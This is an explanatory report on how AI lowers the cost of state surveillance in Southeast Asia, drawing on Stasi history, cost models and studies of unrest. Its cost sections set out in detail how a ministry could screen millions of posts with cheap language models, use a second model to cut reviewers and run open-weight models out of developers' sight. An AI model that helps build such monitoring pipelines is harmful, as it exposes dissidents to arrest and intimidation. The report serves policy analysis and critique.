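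By June 2026, users were also asking about video. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users whose vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system. They asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system to monitor "key persons" online, which would collect their posts, download videos and analyze their meaning on a large scale, and send risk alerts. Such a system could, in principle, find the TikTok video that mocked Min Aung Hlaing over the floods even if its caption never mentioned him. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it. The request does not show that anyone had built such a system.

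### Why a Southeast Asian case could take years to surface

None of these cases shows a Southeast Asian government using a language model to monitor its citizens. The Cambodian operations in OpenAI's reports are criminal. One was a fake dating agency that used ChatGPT to defraud Indonesian men. But the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no government in the region uses language models for surveillance.

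OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models. It learned of the Chinese operations because their staff used ChatGPT for paperwork and programming. If the staff had written their status reports themselves or with an open-weight model, OpenAI would have had nothing to find. The company calls its October 2025 cases a limited snapshot.

Chinese users may also be easier to notice. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so the users in the June 2026 case had to hide their location with VPNs. A police analyst in Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur can simply open an account. The analyst's request to translate or summarise 200 posts would look much like a marketing company's. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably detect attempts to identify people, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

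Court records may not help either. A prosecutor needs the post and proof of who wrote it, but can leave out the software that flagged it. The public learned how Myanmar's firewall worked only after a leak from its supplier, more than three years after the first demonstration. Users noticed straight away that the firewall blocked VPNs, whereas a model that reads public posts has no visible effect on the people who wrote them.

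## How much cheaper does AI make mass monitoring?

Before machines could read text or match faces, a state that wanted to watch everyone needed a large part of the population to do the watching. East Germany came close to this. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that in the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.5 and 0.84 percent of the population. BStU, the archive that keeps the Stasi's files, gives higher figures for 1988, with 91,015 staff and 189,000 informers. The number of informers is an estimate that historians have corrected, and the earlier figure for 1989 was 174,000, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008).

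Between one in 75 and one in 57 East Germans worked for the Stasi, depending on the count. Thailand would need about 360,000 full-time officers and 600,000 informers to match even the lower ratio. Informers cost less than staff because they kept their ordinary jobs, but Stasi officers had to select and recruit them, then meet them regularly in secret. The Stasi had only about two informers for each full-time employee.

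The Stasi's mass surveillance did not save the East German government. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) argues that the Stasi failed to predict the revolution adequately or to suppress it. Its officers shared the Communist Party's ideology, and their reports gave the party a distorted picture of society.

The cost of following one person is easier to estimate. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated what American federal agents would spend to track a suspect around the clock. They put an agent's time at $50 an hour, including benefits, and added fuel and service fees.

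| Method | Agents on duty | Cost per hour | Cost of 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit in five cars | 5 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Covert pursuit on foot | 5 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Radio beeper followed by one car | 2 | $105 to $113 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | None after installation | $0.36 to $10 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | None | $0.04 to $5.21 | $30 to $2,800 |

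The beeper still needs a driver and someone to work the receiver, so it saves only about 60 percent. Over four weeks, the GPS device is 770 times cheaper than the five cars because nobody has to follow the suspect. Of its $240 cost, $200 pays for two agents to spend an hour installing it and an hour removing it.

Bankston and Soltani proposed that American courts treat a tenfold fall in the cost of surveillance as a sign that police need new legal limits, because high costs had protected privacy when the law did not. Their figures leave out equipment and the time spent reviewing the data, which may be minor expenses for one suspect but make up most of the cost of monitoring a whole population.

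### A formula for the cost of monitoring

A surveillance agency's daily cost has four parts:

$$C = F + N c_m + A c_r + E c_e$$

F is the daily cost of fixed infrastructure, such as cameras, servers, software licences and links between databases, with the purchase price spread over the days the equipment lasts. N is the number of items the system screens in a day, such as posts, faces or phone records, and c_m is the machine cost of screening one. A is the number of alerts, and c_r is the cost of having a person review one. E is the number of enforcement actions, such as police visits, arrests or prosecutions, and c_e is their average cost.

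The price of using an AI model directly affects only the second part, N c_m. Better models can also reduce the third by raising fewer false alerts. But the number of alerts grows with the number of items, so an agency that uses cheaper screening to scan twice as many posts will need twice as many reviewers, unless it makes the system less sensitive and accepts that it will miss more.

### Ten million posts a day

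Suppose an interior ministry wants to read ten million public posts a day. A person who spends just under half a minute on each can read 1,000 in a working day, so the ministry needs 10,000 readers. If each reader costs $20 a day, the bill is $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. These numbers are assumptions, and the wage in particular would differ between Phnom Penh and Singapore.

AI companies charge for text by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. If each post takes 200 tokens and the price is $0.10 per million tokens, screening all ten million posts costs $200 a day. That price is realistic for a basic model. The AI Index, a Stanford University yearbook, lists a price of $0.07 per million, which the technology news site Silicon Canals traces to Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B, a small Google model that matched the older GPT-3.5 on a general knowledge test.

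The model will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the posts, officers must review 100,000 false alerts a day. At a little over two minutes each, an officer can review 200 a day, so the ministry needs 500 reviewers, who cost $10,000 a day. If one post in 10,000 is something the ministry wants to find, about 1,000 useful posts a day are mixed in with the false alerts. The ministry has cut its staff to a twentieth of its earlier size, and the model accounts for only 2 percent of the remaining bill.

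A model at the level of GPT-3.5 would probably read Burmese or Khmer badly, so a ministry might pay for a better one. The best recent measure of price comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. They estimate that in mid-2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for $0.0004 a question. At that price per post, screening 10 million posts a day would cost $4,000. The actual cost for short posts is probably lower, because recognising a call to protest takes less reasoning than solving a physics problem.

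Prices vary widely between models. The website Live in the Future gives early-2026 prices of $0.40 per million output tokens for OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano and $14 for its more capable GPT-5.2. At those rates, the 2 billion tokens in the example would cost $800 or $28,000 a day. Both figures are too high because companies usually charge less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes. A ministry that sent every post to the most capable model could spend more on the model than on its reviewers. Screening every post with a cheap model and sending only the doubtful ones to an expensive model would cost less.

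Language affects the price of screening as well as its accuracy. Many models split Burmese, Khmer and Lao into more tokens than English text of the same meaning. If a Burmese post needs five times as many tokens, screening at $0.10 per million tokens costs $1,000 a day instead of $200, which is still a tenth of what the reviewers cost. Video would cost even more, because the model has to process images and speech as well as a caption.

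The table below adds the cost of enforcement but leaves out fixed infrastructure. It assumes that police act against ten people a day, at $1,000 each for officers' time, court work and detention. Ten a day is 3,650 a year, more than the 2,029 arrests for online speech that researchers have counted in Myanmar since the coup.

| Method | Screening | Reviewing alerts | Enforcement | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
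| 10,000 human readers | $200,000 | Included | $10,000 | $210,000 |
| Model at $0.10 per million tokens | $200 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,200 |
| Model at $0.0004 per post | $4,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $24,000 |
| The same model after a 13-fold price fall | $300 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,300 |

Replacing human readers with a model cuts the total cost of monitoring to about a tenth. Making the model 13 times cheaper cuts the remaining cost by only 15 percent. Most of the saving has therefore been available since basic models could first sort posts in the relevant language, and later price cuts add little unless better models also raise fewer false alerts.

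The first row is also somewhat unrealistic. Vietnam could put more than 10,000 soldiers to work online, but few governments in the region would pay that many people to read posts. In Thailand, unpaid volunteers do much of the searching by reporting insults to the monarchy. Without a model, most ministries would leave nearly all posts unread. AI would give them a new capability but increase their spending, by about $5 million a year for screening and review in the third row. That is less than a quarter of the median price of a Chinese surveillance contract, so even a fairly poor government could afford it.

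### The same sum for 487 cameras

Phnom Penh's new police network has 487 cameras. If each camera captures 5,000 faces a day, the software checks about 2.4 million faces against the watchlist daily. At one false alarm per 10,000 faces, it raises about 240 false alarms a day. The number of faces per camera and the false alarm rate are assumptions, because the Cambodian police have published neither.

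Two officers at screens could review 240 alerts in a day. But when they cannot rule out a match, someone has to go and check quickly, because the person in the picture is walking away. If every alert takes two police officers 20 minutes on the street, the false ones take up 160 officer-hours a day, or the full shifts of 20 officers. At $20 a day each, those officers cost $400 a day.

The result depends heavily on the error rate. With one false alarm per 1,000 faces, the police would need 200 officers. At the lower rate, Kuala Lumpur's 10,000 cameras would produce 5,000 false alarms a day and occupy more than 400 officers. Adding names to the watchlist also tends to increase false alarms, because the software has more photographs to confuse with each passer-by. Some people are likely to be misidentified more often than others, since someone who looks like a wanted man may trigger an alarm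 every time he walks to work.

The cameras themselves cost more than the officers in this example. Phnom Penh's earlier network of 200 cameras was part of a $3 million equipment package, or at most $15,000 a camera. At that price, 487 cameras would cost $7.3 million, or about $2,000 a day over ten years, before electricity and repairs. Kuala Lumpur has spent 500 million ringgit on its system, or 50,000 ringgit a camera, a similar price.

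Cheaper language models make almost no difference to the cost of following people through the streets with cameras, because governments still have to buy and maintain the cameras, and matching faces requires separate, specialised software. Language models could reduce the cost of other tasks, such as searching recorded video for a scene described in words or writing up the results.

### How fast are model prices falling?

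Roodman and Bye compared the lowest prices at which AI models reached a given score on five benchmarks at different dates. They estimate that the price falls by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about $0.30 a question to score 75 percent. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, according to Roodman's full report on the work, *The plunging price of thought* (2026).

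The price of AI for much of a surveillance agency's work will probably fall more slowly. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, perhaps because the first company to reach it can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Two years later, the price is falling 4.7-fold a year. Basic sorting of posts in Thai or Indonesian is no longer new, so its price is probably in the slower phase. The steepest fall in the price of understanding coded speech in Khmer may still be ahead.

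The benchmarks are also only a rough guide to police work. None of them tests slang, and the price of a correct chess move doesn't include the cost of having an official approve an arrest. In a comment under the article, Nils Lehr asked how the estimate treats AI companies' losses, since investors who cover them are in effect subsidising customers. If the subsidies ended, prices could rise again for agencies that rent a model. An agency that had downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it, but would have to pay for chips and electricity.

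*The Price of Progress (2025)* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 5 to 10-fold a year. It also found that the price of running the newest frontier models rises 3 to 18-fold a year, because developers keep making them larger and having them reason for longer. An agency whose task stays the same therefore pays less each year, but one that always uses the best available model may pay more.

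For the ministry in the example, a 13-fold fall in screening costs would save little more than a 5-fold fall. Screening accounts for $4,000 of its $24,000 daily costs, so a 5-fold fall would reduce the total to $20,800 and a 13-fold fall to about $20,300.

### Costs that stay when models get cheaper

Data access is the first expense. A ministry can read public posts, but platforms limit automated collection, so the ministry has to maintain software and accounts that get around those limits. Private messages are harder to obtain. The operators of the spyware found on Thai activists' phones had to break into each phone separately. A cheaper AI model would not have helped them break in, but it could have helped them read all the messages they obtained.

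A government that keeps its monitoring secret from AI companies also has to run models on its own hardware. Advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Processing ten million 200-token posts a day requires about 23,000 tokens a second, which a few such chips could probably handle with a small open-weight model. A larger model that reads Burmese well would need more chips. This shifts spending from a per-item cost to fixed infrastructure, which the government has to pay for even when the monitoring finds nothing of interest.

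Connecting databases also takes money and time. Myanmar's immigration staff had to copy paper records for 52 million people and guess at what they could not read. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in countries from the United States to China and found that centralised government data was one of the features that let police use the systems for political punishment. Models can reduce some of the work of connecting databases by reading old forms, matching different spellings of a name and writing the code that links the records. But they cannot supply records that nobody made, and ministries may still refuse to share their files.

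Enforcement costs depend on police, courts and prisons. If reviewers decided that one in 100 of the 100,000 daily alerts deserved a police visit, police would have to make 1,000 visits a day. At $1,000 each, a day's visits would cost $1 million, about 40 times the table's total for the ministry's whole operation. Cambodia's prisons are already so overcrowded that its government could not lock up many more people, even if a model identified them at no cost. It could send more warnings instead, since a phone call costs a tiny fraction of what a trial does. The number of people a government can intimidate may therefore grow much faster than the number it can imprison.

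### Could models review the alerts too?

In the example, 500 people review what the model flags. They account for most of the cost of finding targets, so it matters whether they are needed. A ministry could give the alerts to a stronger model, along with each author's earlier posts and an instruction to discard jokes, quotations and song lyrics.

If this second model costs ten times as much per post, or $0.004, reviewing 100,000 alerts costs $400 a day. If the model discards 19 out of 20 false alerts, 5,000 remain, and 25 officers can check them for $500. Screening and review then cost $4,900 a day instead of $14,000. The ministry has cut its human staff from the original 10,000 readers to 25 officers, a factor of 400.

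Lermen and colleagues kept wrong matches to 1 percent by having a stronger model check the first one's choices, although their system then failed to identify more than half of the people. A ministry could accept a similar miss rate if it only wanted to punish some critics as a warning.

The evidence that models can do harder work is weaker. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees. This is a reason to doubt that models could run an investigation alone, but it is little evidence about whether they can discard 95,000 harmless posts. Deciding whether a post calls for a protest is much easier than writing a research report, and a police ministry may have lower standards than a research group.

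A second model may also repeat the first one's mistakes. If both misread a local football player's nickname as a reference to the prime minister, they will flag the same posts, and the second check will remove far fewer than 19 in 20 false flags. A reviewer who grew up in the country would see the mistake at once. Using models from different developers helps only where the models have learned different things, which is less likely for a language with little text online.

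Some governments may stop checking the model's output. Sania and colleagues found that users of the systems they studied sometimes failed to follow the rules for human oversight, which made it ineffective. A ministry that arrests people based on the model's output alone saves the whole cost of review, while the people it wrongly accuses suffer for its errors. They can do little about it in a closed autocracy, but in a hybrid regime newspapers, judges or voters can learn of wrongful arrests, so the government has more reason to keep reviewers, at least for cases involving well-known people.

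The objection is therefore right about most of the routine work. Even with unreliable second checks, models could plausibly reduce the number of reviewers from 500 to 100. The remaining reviewers would decide whom to act against, which was never a large part of the payroll. With 25 reviewers and ten enforcement actions a day, enforcement makes up two thirds of the $14,900 total, so even a free model could reduce that total by only about 30 percent.

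### What surveillance costs the economy

A ministry's accounts also leave out the harm surveillance does to everyone else. The best estimates of this harm come from East Germany. Lichter and colleagues studied how people fared after reunification, depending on how heavily the Stasi had watched the county where they lived in 1989. Informers who spied on people made up between 0.12 and 1.03 percent of a county's population.

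The Stasi may have recruited more informers in counties that were already poor or rebellious, so a simple comparison of counties could mislead. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. Berlin made nearly all political decisions, but the Stasi's district offices chose their own methods and recruited at different rates, so these neighbours could have similar economies and the same laws but different numbers of informers. To filter out local reasons for recruiting, the researchers predicted each county's informer density from the density in the rest of its district.

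They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, equal to more than a third of the average, reduced people's income by €84 a month and increased the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points, or about five days a year. People from the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less, took less interest in politics and were less likely to start a business. The loss of trust came before the economic losses, and lower education explained much of the link between the two. The Stasi also directly kept some of its critics out of university.

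An earlier version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance (2015)*, linked a higher density of informers to fewer patents per head and more people moving away. If the €84 loss applied to a million workers, they would lose about €1 billion a year, far more than any monitoring budget in the examples above. That comparison is very rough because it applies a rich country's wages to Southeast Asia and assumes AI surveillance does the same kind of damage as informers did.

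A government that replaced informers with AI models might do less harm to personal trust. Informers for East Germany's Stasi were friends, colleagues and neighbours, so people learned to distrust those around them. Someone who fears that software is reading her public posts can still trust her neighbour. Thailand's volunteer complainants are closer to the East German case, since people there have reason to worry about who will report them. People may also trust each other less if they suspect that a private message could reach the police through a friend's infected phone.

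Sebastian Siegloch, one of the researchers, warns in *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, a summary from his institute, ZEW, that the Stasi alone does not explain why eastern Germany is poorer than the west. He also said that the effects of the spying weaken with each generation. They were still visible two decades after the Stasi closed.

Evidence from the United States is less reliable. *Quantifying Privacy*, an unpublished paper by Shah, estimates that FBI operations against Black organisations between 1967 and 1971 widened the income gap between Black and white workers by about 7 percent in the targeted cities. The estimate roughly triples when Shah includes the 1960 census, which shows that the gap was already changing differently in those cities before the operations began. The FBI also set out to disrupt the organisations it watched, so the study cannot separate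 the effects of surveillance from those of disruption.

The losses in both countries fell mainly on citizens, and many came years after the surveillance ended. A government facing an election in two years has little reason to count those losses when it decides whether screening posts is worth $5 million.

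## What do studies find about surveillance and unrest?

Spending $5 million a year on screening posts makes sense for a government only if it reduces protests or keeps the government in power longer. Comparing places with and without surveillance cannot show whether it does, because governments buy the most equipment where they expect trouble. The best attempts to address this problem come from China, where the finance ministry keeps a database of local contracts and counties received surveillance systems at different times.

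### Police contracts and thunderstorms

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched unrest in Chinese prefectures with local police purchases of facial recognition. They took 9,267 unrest events between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a news database. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats. They also picked out 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial recognition companies from almost three million government contracts. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

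A rise of one standard deviation in unrest led police to sign more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter, an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

To find out whether the purchases reduced later unrest, the economists needed a cause of unrest that the police could not influence, and they chose the weather. Storms can keep people at home, while extreme weather can cause hardship that brings them out. The economists took 18 daily measures, including rain, thunder and wind speed, and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. They also took into account whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day, because a storm cannot stop a protest that nobody has planned. They then estimated this equation, simplified here:

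$$U = \beta_1 S + \beta_2 W + \beta_3 (W \times S) + \text{controls}$$

U is unrest in a prefecture during a quarter, W is how far the weather favoured unrest, and S is the stock of facial recognition contracts the police had built up by the previous quarter. All three are in standard deviations. The estimate for β₂ is 0.92, so weather that favours unrest brings more of it. The estimate for β₃ is −0.23, so the effect of such weather fell by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69, in a prefecture with one standard deviation more facial recognition. In average weather the technology made almost no difference to unrest.

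The margin of error is wide, running from roughly zero to about half in the simplest version of the estimate, and the result is only slightly firmer with more controls. Purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, were not random, so prefectures that bought a lot of it may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues therefore ran a placebo test, which repeated the analysis with AI bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals and schools. If well-run or high-tech prefectures simply had less unrest, this AI should also have appeared to weaken the weather's effect on unrest. It reduced that effect by about 5 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Controlling for past police hiring did not change the main result either.

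The placebo test can't rule out the effects of other police measures. A police force that buys facial recognition after a riot may also recruit informers or start visiting known troublemakers, and a hospital would do neither. The study also counts contracts but doesn't measure how officers used the software. Some protests may have moved to a neighbouring prefecture, which would reduce unrest locally but not nationally.

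Facial recognition was better at reducing unrest when combined with more cameras. A one-standard-deviation increase in the two together cut the effect of weather on unrest by more than half, while high-resolution cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. These hiring changes are evidence that surveillance AI saves labour, as the earlier cost estimates suggested.

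The economists write that AI supplies part of the Chinese state's coercive capacity, but that their findings do not show China's stability to be "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)". Lead author Martin Beraja told MIT News in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that the technology seemed "effective in chilling unrest". The unrest also helped the companies that won police contracts after it. They produced about 49 percent more software within two years, and their chance of starting to export tripled. Protests in Chinese cities may thus have improved the products on offer to police in Southeast Asia.

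### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

Surveillance could reduce unrest by helping police arrest organisers, or by showing the government what people want so that it can satisfy them. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, predicts that governments will favour arrests. In his theory, a government faces radicals, who would organise a protest, and moderates, who might join one. If it cannot tell them apart, it has to keep the moderates content with benefits for everyone, such as pensions and clinics. Surveillance that identifies the radicals lets the government arrest them instead, which is cheaper.

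Xu tested this with data from about 2,860 Chinese counties and the rollout of the Golden Shield Project, a national police system built in phases. The first phase connected population databases to identity card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Like Myanmar's PSMS, the system relied mainly on a searchable register and needed little AI. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005. Counties in those prefectures then spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on public security than other counties, depending on the statistical method.

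The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. Xu compared these with other counties using a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. The cameras led to roughly 0.1 extra political prisoners per county each year, a large increase on an average of 0.13. By 2017 the gap between pilot and other counties had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the system, but could not test either explanation.

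The rise in security spending and the fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found come from studies of different years and different technology. The two findings could also both be true, because if surveillance finds more people to arrest, a government can save on patrols and still spend more on prosecutors and courts. Beijing paid for most of the Golden Shield equipment, so the higher local spending went on police work and the courts.

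The evidence that surveillance replaces welfare is weaker. In counties with the first-phase system, security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more than in other counties, and welfare spending by about 31 million yuan less. But the ministry had commended their prefectures for finishing early, so these counties may already have given policing a higher priority. In the second phase, Xu found no change in the number of welfare centres or school pupils, but 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds and smaller harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops. Xu treats harvests as a sign of government support for farming. City cameras are unlikely to have reduced harvests, however, and the pilot counties may have been moving out of farming faster than others.

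### Fewer protests, but do governments last longer?

A government that faces fewer protests can still fall. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) tested both outcomes, protests and government collapse, in autocracies worldwide from 2001 to 2017. The sample includes Malaysia, Singapore, Cambodia and, after its 2014 coup, Thailand, so it covers several hybrid regimes, but it groups them with China and North Korea.

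The study measured digital repression with expert ratings from the Digital Society Project, which Sriyai also used to compare Southeast Asian governments. Its index combines six practices: monitoring, censoring, and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and creating state-controlled alternatives to social media. Only monitoring is surveillance in the strict sense. The six ratings are so closely correlated that the study cannot separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of shutdowns.

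A one-point increase on this index, slightly more than one standard deviation, reduced the chance of any anti-government protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58 percent, so most of these governments still faced protests. Digital repression was also associated with more torture and political killing. Frantz and colleagues conclude that governments use digital tools to find targets for violence, rather than as a milder substitute for it. Xu's prisoner figures also support this conclusion.

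The results for survival are much less clear. About 3.7 percent of the autocracies collapsed in any given year. The risk was about 1.3 percentage points lower for each additional point on the digital repression index, but this result disappeared under two other standard statistical methods. When a government increased its digital repression over time, its chance of falling did not detectably change.

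There were only 41 collapses in the data, so a modest effect would be easy to miss. Governments also expand surveillance when they feel threatened. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at Glance, 2022) describes a game-theory model in which governments and their opponents each act on what they expect the other to do. A ruler who expects a serious challenge would then spend more on preventing it. Surveillance could therefore help rulers a great deal and still appear useless in the data, because the rulers who used it most were in the most danger.

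### What frightened people do not post

Other researchers argue that repression makes surveillance less accurate. An AI model learns to recognise dissent from examples, and the more a government represses its citizens, the fewer examples there are, because people who fear arrest stop voicing dissent. Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

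*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes Yang's experiment on censorship in China, which used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score political sensitivity. The model's accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises, when people suddenly wrote things it had rarely seen. Training on more posts from China barely helped, because the people who wrote them had censored themselves too. Training on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved accuracy significantly.

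This could be a serious weakness, because a censor needs the software most in a crisis. WeChat, Weibo and Douyin are among the platforms that have adopted AI tools to scan text, photos and video in real time (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). But the Twitter result also suggests a way around the problem. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and a co-author point out that data from democracies can improve AI used for repression. Frontier models have already been trained on huge amounts of text from the open internet, including criticism of most governments, so a police agency that uses one does not have to train it on its own citizens' cautious posts. The problem is likely to last longer in Khmer or Lao than in Chinese or Indonesian, because there is much less Khmer and Lao text online.

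Censored AI models may miss things when a state uses them to watch its critics. Chinese rules require AI companies to restrict political answers. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex in an interview in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that DeepSeek had refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and had got others wrong. A Southeast Asian police force would have less trouble, since it could choose a model without those restrictions, or a Chinese one that limits answers about Chinese politics but not about Thai politics.

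Even a well-trained model cannot detect opinions that people keep to themselves, but a government may not need to know them. A reader commenting on Farrell's article objected that the Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 without especially good data on what its subjects think, helped by a divided, weakly organised opposition. Yang's experiment shows that repression makes censorship software less accurate, but it doesn't measure whether the errors have ever endangered a government.

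### Officials, rivals and angry crowds

Rulers also depend on officials for information. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could make it an advantage for dictatorships to concentrate information in one place, which had once been a handicap. Farrell and two co-authors replied that officials falsify figures that affect their careers, and that AI trained on false figures repeats them. For example, a district chief who wants a promotion has good reason to underreport unrest, even if he uses AI.

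This objection applies more to official statistics than to social media. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that China often leaves posts about local corruption uncensored so that the central government can monitor local officials. Software that reads those posts bypasses the district chief, and Roberts thinks AI might reduce governments' dependence on people with interests of their own. Jennifer Pan of Stanford, interviewed alongside her, was less sure that AI would save effort, because it also produces much more text for governments to sort through.

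Surveillance does little to protect a ruler from the people who run it. A security chief planning a coup can leave his own name off the watchlist and read the ruler's messages. But Frantz and colleagues found that coups brought down only 9 percent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, compared with about a third of those that fell between 1946 and 2000. Xu suggests that surveillance could reduce the risk of a coup further, since a ruler who stops protests early needs the army less. However, if 25 officers and an AI model replace 10,000 human readers, a plotter has far fewer people to win over.

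Mistakes and abuses can also create opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that every system must set a threshold for flagging someone as a risk. A low threshold angers the many innocent people it flags, while a high one misses real organisers. They argue that China has swung between the two. During the pandemic, a coloured code on people's phones determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, demonstrations against the lockdowns broke out in several cities, and within weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions.

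The police still detained or pressured some of the demonstrators. The protests show that surveillance cannot contain a grievance shared by millions, but the main grievance was the lockdowns. The Henan officials also seem to have changed the health codes deliberately, so the scandal was about abuse of power and had little to do with the choice of threshold.

In Iran, a harsher example, the government installed AI street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, and many women defied the code anyway. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. Surveillance did not prevent the uprising or the kind of repression it is supposed to make unnecessary.

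Better AI could reduce false alarms to a manageable number, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say it cannot solve the problem. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people to find ten real threats and wrongly flags about 10,000. With 99.99 percent accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 100, few enough for a small team to check. Their stronger argument is that people adapt by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or moving to private chats, which a more accurate model would not prevent.

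In experiments described in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu found that digital and in-person surveillance both deterred people from taking part in politics, and that digital surveillance could spread without much resistance because people hardly notice it. Fear of surveillance may wear off, however. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance makes people in China more likely to follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. If so, a government has to continue punishing some people to keep others afraid.

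### Do the Chinese results apply to hybrid regimes?

Almost all the detailed evidence comes from China, a one-party state. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a study of Huawei's foreign deals, says there is virtually no quantitative evidence on whether Chinese technology transfers help other governments repress people. Police in China have less to fear from judges and newspapers than police in Malaysia do, so the same software would probably lead to fewer arrests in Malaysia.

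Hybrid governments can also lose power in ways that facial recognition does little to prevent, so even a large effect on protest can have only a small effect on their survival. Protests brought down 23 percent of the autocracies that fell between 2001 and 2017, and elections brought down about as many. If surveillance had halved the number that protests brought down and changed nothing else, the total number of collapses would have fallen by about 12 percent, and the yearly risk of collapse would have dropped from 3.7 to about 3.3 percent. This rough estimate may understate the effect of surveillance, because some of those elections took place during mass protests.

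Xu's theory also needs adjusting for a country with real elections. Moderates who lose a clinic or a pension can vote against the government, even if the police have arrested everyone who might have organised a march. A hybrid government therefore has more reason than a Chinese county to maintain welfare spending and use surveillance to target it.

An elected government can still punish its opponents with nothing more advanced than a searchable list of voters. Xu gives the example of Venezuela in 2004, when Hugo Chávez's government identified several million people who had tried to remove him from office and circulated their names among officials in a program called Maisanta. Researchers later found that these voters' earnings had dropped by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The study does not show that this kept Chávez in power.

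If Yang is right that AI performs worse as repression increases, it should perform better in hybrid regimes, where opposition parties campaign openly and people still complain online. A model in Malaysia or the Philippines has far more honest criticism to learn from than one in China. Hybrid governments may therefore have better information about their opponents than closed autocracies do, but less freedom to act on it.

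### Would language models have the same effect?

None of these studies measured the effect of language models on unrest. Frantz and colleagues' data end in 2017 and Beraja and colleagues' in 2020, before today's models existed. The facial recognition result also may not apply to language models, because the two technologies do different jobs. Anastasopoulos and Lian distinguish between confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, which AI does fairly well, and picking out dangerous people from millions of strangers, which it does badly. Police use facial recognition mainly for the first task, while a ministry that uses a language model to screen ten million posts a day for future organisers is attempting the second.

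Language models, on the other hand, could find posts inviting people to a protest before cameras could identify anyone there. This would help the police most when little-known people organise a protest online over several days, leaving time to identify and warn them. It would help much less when the police already know the leaders, or when a crowd gathers within hours of a shooting or a sudden rise in fuel prices.

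## Has surveillance kept Southeast Asian governments in power?

The history of a single country can sometimes show whether a government's surveillance equipment was running before its crisis began and what else helped that government survive, which statistics from dozens of countries cannot. Each case below describes what threatened the government, which surveillance it already had, what happened, and what else could explain the result. Several rulers were in most danger from people they already knew, such as a sacked deputy or an army chief, and monitoring the public does little to protect against such people.

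### Malaysia bought a system a month before it lost

The United Malays National Organisation (UMNO) and its coalition, Barisan Nasional, lost the general election of 9 May 2018 after winning every one since independence in 1957. Their government had probably bought spyware by then. In 2015 a hacker leaked files from Hacking Team, an Italian company whose software takes over a target's phone or computer. Malay Mail reported that one invoice listed the prime minister's office as an active client. The invoice does not show whom the office watched, if anyone.

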